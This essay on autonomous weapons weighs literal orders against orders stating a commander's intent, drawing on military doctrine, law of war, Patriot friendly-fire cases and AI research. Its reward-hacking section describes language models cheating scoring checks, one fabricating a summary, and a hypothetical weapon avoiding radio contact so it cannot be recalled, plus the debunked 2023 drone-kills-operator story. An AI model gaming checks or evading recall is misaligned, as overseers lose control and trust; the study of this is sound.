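# Commander's Intent and Human Control in Autonomous Weapons

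## Autonomous weapons, commander's intent and human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further intervention by an operator. People still have to give it orders before launch, and they can do so in two ways. A literal order names the task, such as which targets to strike, and leaves the weapon no room to take the task's purpose into account. An intent order gives the weapon a purpose and limits, and lets it choose some of the actions. Soldiers, lawyers and disarmament campaigners disagree about whether a machine should ever receive an intent order, and about how much choice such an order should leave it.

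American policy on autonomous weapons is changing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update its rules, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about this step. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

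### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the definition arguably covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

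A remotely piloted drone does not qualify. Its operator sits somewhere else but flies it and decides on every use of its weapons.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It can track the selected targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the final approach without help. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight and strike even after losing the radio signal. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a model of tank.

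The directive classes some weapons as autonomous even though a supervisor can watch and call off an attack, because they can fire without anyone's approval. People in the field often say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, "on the loop" if an operator can stop it, and "out of the loop" if no operator selects its targets or can stop it.

Human control depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security cites the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. An armed force can therefore limit a weapon to a list of targets even if it can choose its own. A literal order sets roughly this kind of limit, which an order stating the commander's intent may remove.

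### Commander's intent and mission command

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its method and its end state, which is the situation the commander wants when the operation is over. It is meant to guide subordinates when events depart from the plan. For example, a lieutenant might be ordered to hold a hill so that a convoy can pass safely below it. If the convoy takes another road, a lieutenant who knows that purpose will see that the hill no longer matters, while one who was told only to hold the hill would stay and fight for it.

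Under mission command, superiors say what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. The approach goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics". According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals stopped directing everything from the centre mainly because new technology had stretched battles over longer distances and speeded them up. NATO has since made mission command its overall philosophy of command. The armed forces of the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all profess it but differ a good deal in how far they practise it.

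Commander's intent is useful because plans fail when the enemy does something unexpected, and communications fail because of jamming, distance or the death of the person at the other end. The subordinate on the spot also often sees what headquarters cannot. A subordinate who knows the purpose of a task can then adapt instead of carrying on with it or waiting for new instructions. Autonomous weapons are attractive under much the same conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, they are expected to be used in operations where communications are poor or absent.

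What works for lieutenants will not necessarily work for machines. John Boyd, an American air force colonel and strategist, likened the German practice to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to make his actions serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in how to do it. Such a contract works only if both parties can keep it. Hepworth and colleagues favour bringing autonomous systems into mission command, but they also list what it requires besides a well-written statement of intent, including mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. For a number of the principles of mission command, their answer to whether machines can meet them is "Yes and No", depending on context.

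### Human control, human judgment and the law of war

Meaningful human control is the requirement, without an agreed definition, that people keep real control over the use of force and not a nominal role in it. Article 36, a British campaign group that takes its name from a treaty article on the review of new weapons, first used the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy. By May 2014 it was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, recount. They proposed giving it three parts:

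- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the action is lawful;
- sound design, testing and training make their control effective.

Some advocates of the phrase regard it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law, while others want a new rule that could forbid a weapon even if its users could meet every existing legal requirement.

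The United States has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive sets for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not require manual control. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the conditions on the ground and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act by itself. American officials say they deliberately keep "appropriate" flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who determines it. A careful decision before launch may satisfy the American standard, but some campaigners whom Horowitz and Scharre discuss want human judgment in every individual decision to use lethal force.

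Under both standards, the law of war still binds the people who plan and launch attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules matter most. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at what is military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, require attackers to verify targets, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

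### The river crossing

Suppose a commander wants a river crossing closed to enemy supplies until 06:00. Five enemy bridging vehicles, which carry and lay sections of military bridge, are on the east bank. The commander has an autonomous weapon but may not have a radio link to it after launch.

The literal order is to destroy the five bridging vehicles on the east bank. Their destruction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the commander wants, which is a closed crossing. All five vehicles could be destroyed and the crossing could still be open. The intent order is to keep the crossing closed to enemy supplies until 06:00, within limits that the commander sets. It can also grant latitude to refrain, latitude to substitute, or both. Latitude to refrain lets the weapon hold fire when a listed strike would no longer serve the purpose. Latitude to substitute lets it choose a target, time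 or place that no person listed.

After launch, one of three things happens.

| Event | What a literal weapon might do | What an intent-following weapon might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicles withdraw | Follow them and destroy them, though they no longer serve the crossing | Hold fire, and keep watch in case they come back before 06:00 |
| A civilian bus stops among them | Strike the vehicles, unless a separate safety rule prevents it | Wait for the bus to leave, or give up the strike |
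| The enemy starts using a civilian ferry one kilometre away | Destroy the five vehicles and finish, while supplies cross by ferry | With latitude to refrain only, strike the vehicles and try to report the ferry; with latitude to substitute, perhaps attack the ferry |

"Following intent" is shorthand for software comparing sensor data with a stored version of the commander's purpose and acting on the result. The example holds whether or not a machine can understand a purpose as a person does.

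The withdrawal favors the intent-following weapon less clearly than it seems to. "On the east bank" could describe the vehicles or limit where the weapon may strike them. If the weapon's programmers treat it as a limit, the literal weapon finds an empty bank and attacks nothing, which is what the commander would want. The intent-following weapon can misjudge whether the vehicles have left for good or are waiting under trees nearby. The commander may also want them destroyed for reasons missing from the statement of intent, for example because surviving vehicles could bridge another river the next day.

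Just Security describes a close parallel that current American definitions do not settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the choice of that formation. In both cases, a person made a sound choice, but the facts behind it changed before the weapon arrived.

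In the bus example, a weapon that follows its order literally need not be reckless. Its designers could forbid any strike while a civilian vehicle is within a set distance, and the software could apply that rule without any information about why the crossing matters. The order's purpose adds a reason to wait, because delay would do little harm to the commander's plan while no enemy is crossing. If an enemy convoy were about to cross, delay would do much more harm, and the software would have to weigh the passengers' lives against the military gain. Proportionality requires that judgment, which many critics least want a machine to make.

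The ferry is an even harder case because nobody put it on a list. The commander may have used "crossing" to mean only this stretch of bank, or any means of getting supplies over the river. The ferry might also carry ammunition on one trip and families on the next. A human subordinate could ask what the commander meant, if the radio worked. A weapon with latitude to substitute targets might settle both what "crossing" means and whether to attack the ferry in one step.

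### The claim and the objection

The case for intent orders begins with the fact that orders go out of date. Once the bridging vehicles have gone, a weapon that chases them down the road kills their crews for a reason that has lapsed, and the commander, out of contact, cannot stop it. If the weapon has not been given the purpose, nobody, including the commander, exercises judgment at the moment of the strike. If human control is worth having because it makes force serve human purposes, a weapon that stops when the purpose has lapsed is under better control than one that carries on. Hepworth and colleagues argue along these lines that meaningful human control, as usually conceived, assumes simple machines and close supervision, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. Supporters can also cite a 2018 white paper in which the US government argued that automated target identification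 and engagement can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians. This supports their case only in part, because a perfectly accurate weapon can still hit five vehicles that no longer matter.

Critics answer that interpreting intent means deciding what to attack. A commander who orders the crossing closed has made no decision about the ferry. If the weapon sinks it, the software made that choice, and calling the result "the commander's intent" credits the commander with a decision that no person made. The problem is worst when events move far from the plan, because latitude is then most useful but the commander has foreseen least of what the weapon would strike. Horowitz and Scharre report that some critics think people should weigh civilian deaths against military advantage even if a machine could do so lawfully, because the weighing is a moral act and machines are not moral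 agents. Responsibility is also a difficulty, since a court can punish an officer who badly misreads an order but not a robot. Better software would not answer these objections, because they don't depend on machines interpreting intent badly.

Supporters can fall back on a narrower position, that the weapon should have latitude only to refrain from striking, because a weapon that holds fire selects no one to attack. A critic can reply that the weapon still acts on its own interpretation of the commander's purpose when it cancels a strike that a person ordered. If that interpretation is wrong and the vehicles come back at 05:00, the supplies will get across and the commander's own soldiers will suffer the consequences.

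## When a literal task order defeats its own purpose

A weapon's software needs something it can observe and count. Destroyed vehicles are easier to track than whether a river crossing is "closed to enemy supplies until 06:00." Counting destroyed bridging vehicles is a reasonable proxy as long as those vehicles are the enemy's only way over the river. The case against literal orders concerns what the weapon does when the count no longer shows whether supplies can cross.

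### How a weapon satisfies a proxy and misses the purpose

The process is clearest if engineers train the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and the training strengthens those that raise a numerical score. It goes roughly like this:

1. The engineers pick a score they can measure, say one point for each bridging vehicle destroyed.
2. In the training scenarios the vehicles are always about to bridge the river, so the actions that earn points also close the crossing.
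3. Training strengthens those actions. A tendency to close crossings and a tendency to destroy vehicles would earn the same points, so the score does not favour one over the other.
4. In the field, something happens that the scenarios left out, and destroying vehicles no longer helps. The weapon goes on destroying them.

Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but the model's developers or users did not intend it. By that definition, a weapon games its task when it gets a top score for pointless strikes, but not when it simply misses its targets.

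In the river example, suppose the weapon scores 1 point for each vehicle it destroys, while the commander values only a closed crossing, which is worth 10 points. The vehicles withdraw at 03:00, which closes the crossing. Suppose also that the programmers took "on the east bank" to describe the vehicles rather than set a boundary, so the weapon is allowed to follow them.

| Course of events | Weapon's score | Value to the commander |
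| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles withdraw, weapon holds fire | 0 | 10 |
| Vehicles withdraw, weapon pursues and destroys all five | 5 | 10 |
| Vehicles stay, weapon destroys all five, supplies cross by ferry | 5 | 0 |

The pursuit earns the weapon 5 points and adds nothing to the commander's 10. It would probably leave a real commander worse off, because it uses up munitions, kills the vehicles' crews needlessly and takes the weapon down roads that civilians use. The ferry case is worse for the commander, but the score is again 5. A headquarters that received only the score could not tell whether the crossing was closed.

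The same score rewards the weapon for ignoring or avoiding a recall. Suppose the radio link returns briefly at 03:10, when the weapon has destroyed two of the vehicles, and the commander orders it home. It would score 2 points by obeying and 5 by carrying on. The engineers could subtract 4 points for ignoring a recall, which would reduce the 5 to 1 and make obeying the better choice. But the penalty applies only to recalls that the weapon receives. If there is a one-in-five chance of a recall before the first strike, a weapon that obeys recalls and stays within radio range would score 4 points on average, while one that flies behind a ridge where no signal reaches it would score 5. The score therefore favours avoiding contact, even if nobody has programmed the weapon to be hostile towards the commander.

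This failure requires a weapon that chooses its actions by expected score and can affect whether recalls arrive. A simpler machine that works through a stored list of targets does not weigh recall against anything, and an abort command can disarm it even if targets remain on the list. Such a machine might still chase the five vehicles down the road, but it would not try to keep a recall from arriving.

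### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The best-known story of a weapon resisting its operator is a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites but needed a human operator's final permission to attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and the operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. After its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

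The story spread widely online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation* quotes a notice that the society added to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and called the simulation a hypothetical from outside the military. The Air Force also said it had run no such simulation.

The story therefore provides no evidence of how any drone behaves, but it follows the same logic as the recall example, with the tower in place of the ridge. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* reasonably asked why designers would take points away for attacking friendly forces when they could rule out such attacks, for example by geofencing, which stops a drone from operating outside set boundaries. Unlike a penalty, a hard limit still holds when the drone could earn more points by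 breaking it.

### Experiments on models that exploit a task's wording

For years the standard examples of proxy gaming came from games. A program that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit targets worth points and never finished the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes such cases to ignorance, since the program had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played.

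Ignorance of the user's intention does not explain the newer cases. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that returned the correct answer from the scoring program's memory and disabled a step needed to time the code properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks but in every run on one research task, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function on tasks of that kind.

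The behaviour also occurs outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of them without coding, and every frontier model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked up how the checking program worked, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary for the missing article. In another, some models that were short of a sales quota logged invalid sales to reach it, much as a weapon might pad its count of vehicles. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed more often, by 32% to 170%.

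In these settings a model could sometimes reach the target only by cheating, but *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made cheating optional in two of its three tasks. Seven frontier agents had to predict values in a table, and in one task many of the test records came from the same sources as the training records. An agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of finding the general pattern, which raised its visible score but failed on a hidden test with new sources. Across all three tasks, the judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Half of the runs included instructions warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

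*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, found that stronger models generally cheated more. These percentages cannot be applied to weapons, because they come from language models doing office and laboratory work, and many weapons run on hand-written rules. The mechanism may still apply to any weapon whose makers train it on a score.

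The experiments also raise a problem for supporters of intent orders. A model can correctly state what its user wants and still do something else for a higher score, so adding the commander's purpose to the orders of a weapon trained to destroy vehicles might change little. The training would have to change too, perhaps by rewarding the commander's intended end state.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on literal execution. The researchers built 64 software and research tasks whose instructions left out requirements that the agent could discover from the project itself. In their running example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments, but the records show that most payments that timed out had gone through. An agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. The researchers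 told models to treat the instruction either as the complete specification or as evidence of what the task required. Models that treated it as evidence scored 16 to 34 points higher on the share of requirements met.

This supports the case against literal orders, but with a large qualification. Even when the eight frontier models were told to treat the instruction as evidence, their task completion rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with the full specification. The researchers had also made sure that the evidence for each missing requirement existed and pointed to one answer, whereas an enemy at a river crossing would try to make the evidence misleading.

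### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The system acted on classification rules that did not fit the situation. It had not learned to maximise a score, so this was not proxy gaming.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and by other features, such as the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were "very broad" and covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met these criteria, and a fault had probably stopped its transponder from replying.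 The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the crew had followed their self-defence rules. The American investigation reached the same conclusion, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

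The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 came closer to a literal order defeating its purpose. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, describes how units responded to the Tornado incident. They left the Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher would engage the track at once, and one did. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead.

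These were two of only eleven engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the army's efforts to fit the system to its operators. The other nine were successful engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success but called the system's largely automatic protocol a poor match for the conditions. The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights.

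A better grasp of purpose probably would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew knew what they were there to protect, but they did not know that the object on their radar was friendly. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a similar error by a person. Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. Ramos authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In the F/A-18 case, someone who understood what the director meant would have held fire, but so would a system with separate commands for preparing and engaging. The British inquiry called for much tighter classification criteria, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. Neither summary proposed software that interprets a commander's intent.

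### What a narrower literal order can do

An advantage of literal orders is that people can predict and test what they permit. Suppose the weapon may fire only when it recognises a bridging vehicle, the vehicle is within 300 metres of the crossing, no civilian vehicle is within 200 metres of the target, and the order has not expired. Testers can try all sixteen combinations of these four yes-or-no conditions and check that the weapon fires in only one. They cannot list every case for "keep the crossing closed", because there is no obvious limit to the number of events that might affect the crossing.

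This predictability applies to the rule but not to the sensors. A weapon that mistakes a ferry for a bridging vehicle will follow the rule and sink the ferry. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude, but not in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. A riverbank with a bus on it is more like close ground combat. Testing also helps only if someone acts on the results. Hawley found in 2007 that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it.

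The narrow order does deal with the withdrawal, much as a strict reading of "on the east bank" would, because the withdrawing vehicles leave the 300-metre zone. A short time limit also helps. If the commander launches at 02:00 with an order that expires after an hour, the weapon cannot act on facts more than an hour old, and it gains nothing by avoiding a recall after 03:00.

The weapon must not be able to break these limits in exchange for a higher score. Thaman found that simple changes to the task environment that made cheating harder cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing success at the tasks, a much larger effect than Prasad and colleagues got from a warning in the instructions. Limits set in advance also matter more as machines work for longer without supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures in the use of AI agents, finds that as agents become more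 autonomous, people control them less by correcting them as they work and more by setting constraints beforehand or stopping them after they have gone wrong.

Because each order lasts only one hour, the commander would need four launches to cover the crossing from 02:00 to 06:00, or a radio link good enough to renew the order. The order also does nothing about the ferry, so the supplies could still get across.

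A narrow order can still produce a pointless strike if its purpose lapses without changing any of the four conditions. Suppose the enemy's supply column turns back twenty kilometres away while the bridging vehicles stay parked by the river. A weapon that follows the order literally strikes them anyway. A weapon that followed intent would do better only if it learned that the column had turned back, and a radio link that could deliver that news could also deliver a recall. Freedom to hold fire therefore helps mainly when the weapon's own sensors can detect that a strike has become pointless and the commander cannot reach the weapon. For example, the vehicles might have already unloaded their bridge sections somewhere else. Even then, a planner who anticipated this could have added "still loaded" as a fifth condition.

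## Which targeting decisions an intent order leaves open

A narrow literal order can keep the weapon from chasing vehicles that have withdrawn, but it does not cover a ferry that nobody listed. An intent order might cover the ferry, but critics object that the weapon would then be deciding what to attack. Deciding what to attack involves several separate decisions, and an intent order need not delegate all of them to the weapon.

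### The decisions inside one attack

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the planning that NATO completes before anyone launches a weapon, based on the alliance's doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's governing council sets the end state and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander of the operation turns these into military objectives. Staff officers then study the enemy, propose specific targets and check each one against the objectives and the law, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. Planners match weapons to the approved targets and estimate the civilian harm.

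At the river crossing, the same work comes down to seven decisions.

| Decision | Literal order | Intent order, latitude to refrain only | Intent order, both kinds of latitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Class of target | Commander (bridging vehicles) | Commander | Weapon, within the commander's limits; it might add ferries |
| Particular target | Commander (the five on the east bank) | Commander lists them; weapon may spare some | Weapon |
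| Time and place | Commander | Commander; weapon may wait within the approved period | Weapon, within the commander's limits |
| Means | Commander, by choosing what to launch | Commander | Commander; weapon may choose among the munitions it carries |
| Acceptable civilian harm | Commander, before launch | Commander, before launch | Commander sets a limit or price; weapon applies it to targets the commander has not seen |
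| Whether to call it off | Commander, while the radio works, or a preset abort rule | Weapon as well as commander | Weapon as well as commander |

The commander sets the purpose under both kinds of latitude. Latitude to refrain mainly lets the weapon call off a strike. Latitude to substitute also lets it choose the target, which leaves it much of the judgment about civilian harm. The objection that a machine is deciding what to attack is therefore an objection to latitude to substitute.

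Even a literal order can leave the particular target open. An order to attack "any bridging vehicle within 300 metres of the crossing" doesn't specify individual vehicles, so the weapon has to find the ones that fit. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls the conditions under which a system will apply force its target profile, and notes that every weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself needs one. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, has asked whether "select" in the American definition means selecting a target or only detecting it, according to the Future of Life Institute. A weapon that matches vehicles to a profile does something close to detecting. But the ferry fits no description that the commander approved, so a weapon that attacks it has in effect extended its own profile.

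Commanders can also settle some of these decisions and leave others open. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that such limits on area, target category and duration can give a commander more control than a last-minute chance to intervene.

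### Latitude to refrain and latitude to substitute

A weapon with latitude to refrain can strike all, some, or none of the targets on its list, so a lawyer who has cleared all five vehicles has cleared every target it is permitted to strike. Nobody can do that check in advance for a weapon with latitude to substitute, because its list isn't finished at launch. A weapon that misapplies its purpose omits a strike that someone wanted if it refrains, but if it substitutes, it hits a target that nobody approved.

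Whether a delayed strike counts as refraining or as substitution depends on the time limit the commander set. Suppose a bus stops among the vehicles at 02:30, and the weapon waits until 04:00 to strike. If the commander approved strikes at any time before 06:00, the weapon has only refrained for a while. If the approval ended at 03:00, the strike at 04:00 is a substitution, even though the vehicles were on the list. The commander may have set that limit because refugees were due on the road at 03:30.

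In most of the examples supporters give, the machine needs at most the freedom to hold fire. In *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), Corbett, an American army intelligence officer, imagines drones that lose their radio links while searching for enemy equipment. Their unit has already ranked the targets it wants and marked the areas to search. The drones visit those areas in order, compare what their cameras detect with the list, and fly back towards their operators until they can transmit the coordinates. They change how they travel and report, but they don't fire. Corbett recommends "specific, close-ended tasks" partly to keep people involved in decisions to kill.

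*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes formations of machines that carry out a commander's intent while out of contact. In its main example, the commander authorises strikes on enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor and requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The machines choose individual vehicles, but only of the type and in the area the commander has set. The essay also reserves for humans the judgment of whether a strike "serves or undermines political objectives". Read strictly, this would limit even the machines' freedom to hold fire, though the essay presumably means larger decisions than whether to strike a few vehicles.

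The best argument for letting a weapon refrain from an attack may be that people also lose track of why they are attacking. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that staff who become absorbed in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". A weapon that can call off a pointless strike corrects this fault without anyone having to trust it to choose a new target, though it cannot help in the ferry case.

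### The price of the ferry

Suppose the software estimates that striking only the listed vehicles gives a 0.70 chance of a closed crossing, and that striking the ferry as well gives 0.90. A closed crossing is worth 10 to the commander. The first plan is then worth 0.70 × 10 = 7 and the second 0.90 × 10 = 9, so the ferry strike adds 2. Software that simply maximises the expected value of the end state will sink the ferry unless someone has priced the civilian harm above 2. In general, it attacks an unlisted target whenever

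value of the end state × increase in the chance of reaching it > price of the expected civilian harm.

If the commander rates the crossing at 20 instead of 10, the gain from sinking the ferry doubles from 2 to 4. A penalty of 3 for sinking it would then no longer protect the passengers, although nothing about the ferry has changed. Uncertainty about who is aboard also weakens their protection. Suppose the penalty for sinking a ferry full of families is 6, and the software estimates a one in four chance that families are aboard. The expected penalty is 1.5, which is less than the gain, so the software attacks. It would have held fire if it had been certain that families were aboard.

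The 0.90 is also a forecast made by the weapon. If the enemy has rafts hidden upstream, sinking the ferry might raise the chance to only 0.75, a gain of 0.5. Such forecasts are hard even for people with far more time than the weapon at the river, which has minutes. In Ekelhof's example of an oil refinery, planners need specialists to work out what a strike would do, and hitting the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. Analysing a whole system of targets can take many months.

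Someone has to decide how much civilian harm the weapon may accept for a given military advantage. Programmers could set this trade-off when they build the weapon, but they know nothing about this river and have no authority over the operation. The commander could set it before launch, but without knowing that there would be a ferry. If engineers train the software on examples of past decisions, it may learn an implicit trade-off that nobody chose and that can't easily be read. In NATO's process, by contrast, the commander receives an estimate of the likely civilian harm from an attack on a known target and weighs it against the military advantage of that attack. Whether a trade-off fixed in advance could satisfy the law is a separate question.

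A supporter can fairly answer that commanders already trade civilian harm against military gain, and that a lawyer could at least read a written number, object to it and have it raised. But a single number can leave out serious harms. The ferry might be the only way for people on the east bank to reach a hospital, and a number that counts deaths on board would miss this. A ban on attacking anything outside the listed classes avoids the problem, at a loss of 2 in this example. A commander who can't accept that loss, and who knows about the ferry, can have people assess it before launch and put it on the list.

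### Roff's argument about target lists

When the weapon sinks the ferry, it has added an entry to its own target list. Roff (2014), in *The Strategic Robot Problem*, objects to weapons having this ability. Roff examined how armed forces create military objectives and derive targets from them, while much of the debate at the time concerned whether robots could tell civilians from combatants. A weapon that receives only an objective has to derive the targets itself. Roff argues that making target lists is inherently strategic, so handing it to a machine undermines existing command structures and leaves humans redundant.

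The checks in NATO's targeting process suggest why a target list is strategic. Before proposing a target, staff ask whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, whether the effect of striking it fits the end state, and what would happen if they left it alone. Someone at headquarters may know that the commander's own army will need a ferry next week, or that a government is negotiating with the town that runs it, but a weapon's cameras can't detect either fact.

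This argument is strongest against an open-ended objective such as "cut the enemy's supply lines", which could lead to almost anything. An order that covers one stretch of river until 06:00 leaves much less to derive. Some choices remain even then, because the units that carry out NATO attacks repeat the earlier planning steps in more detail and so face smaller versions of the same choices. Roff's problem hardly arises with latitude to refrain, because people have written the target list and the weapon can only remove targets from it.

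Even if the list is kept out of the weapon, software can still produce it. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes an American tool that would generate the options but leave the choice to a commander. According to Ekelhof, intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting, so the debate should be about autonomy in targeting as a whole and not just in weapons. If a commander approves the ferry as a target seconds after a program suggests it, the decision is formally human, but hardly anyone has asked the questions that make the list strategic.

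Roff's later writing leaves more room for delegation. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, published ten years after the original paper, she describes human control as a set of processes and rules rather than physical control over a weapon. She points out that armies have never had complete physical control of a weapon after release, whether it was a slingshot or a missile. She calls permissible delegation "the rub" of the debate, and thinks an autonomous aircraft that assesses threats and chooses which munition to use against them could be entirely permissible. The question for an intent order is then which of the seven decisions a commander may delegate to a machine.

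### Human subordinates as a comparison

Supporters can reply to Roff that human subordinates routinely derive targets from objectives. Under mission command, a lieutenant ordered to keep the crossing closed would be expected to notice the ferry and act on it. Nobody would say that the lieutenant had undermined the chain of command or made the commander redundant.

The comparison shows that delegating a target choice is not wrong in itself, but not how much to delegate or to whom. Commanders give a new lieutenant less freedom than one they have served with for years, and they judge both by how well each has handled earlier orders. *The Autonomous Battlefield* likens the process to delegation to trusted subordinates, but adds that because these subordinates are software, the targets and constraints have to be more explicit and commanders must program fail-safes instead of assuming them. This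 resembles a detailed order more than the short statement of intent that a lieutenant would get.

A lieutenant also fills in what the commander left out. Few officers need to be told not to drown families to delay a supply run by three hours. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) found that commanders could convey very little of their understanding of a situation to robots, which might then carry out an order in ways the commander found counterintuitive. For example, a robotic squad might sacrifice some of its machines to draw fire, which isn't necessarily a bad tactic but would surprise a commander who had human squads in mind.

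That survey predates modern language models, which can infer a good deal of unstated meaning. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, still maintain that AI systems cannot accurately interpret intent, and they want immediate human approval whenever a system designates or engages a target. But they report no experiment testing that claim, and the works they cite for it date from 2020, so whether current systems can interpret intent accurately still needs to be tested.

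Human judgment can also fail, as the friendly fire in Afghanistan shows. Ramos, who authorised it, thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting software make the decision. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A weapon cannot take responsibility in that way, even though it can log what it did.

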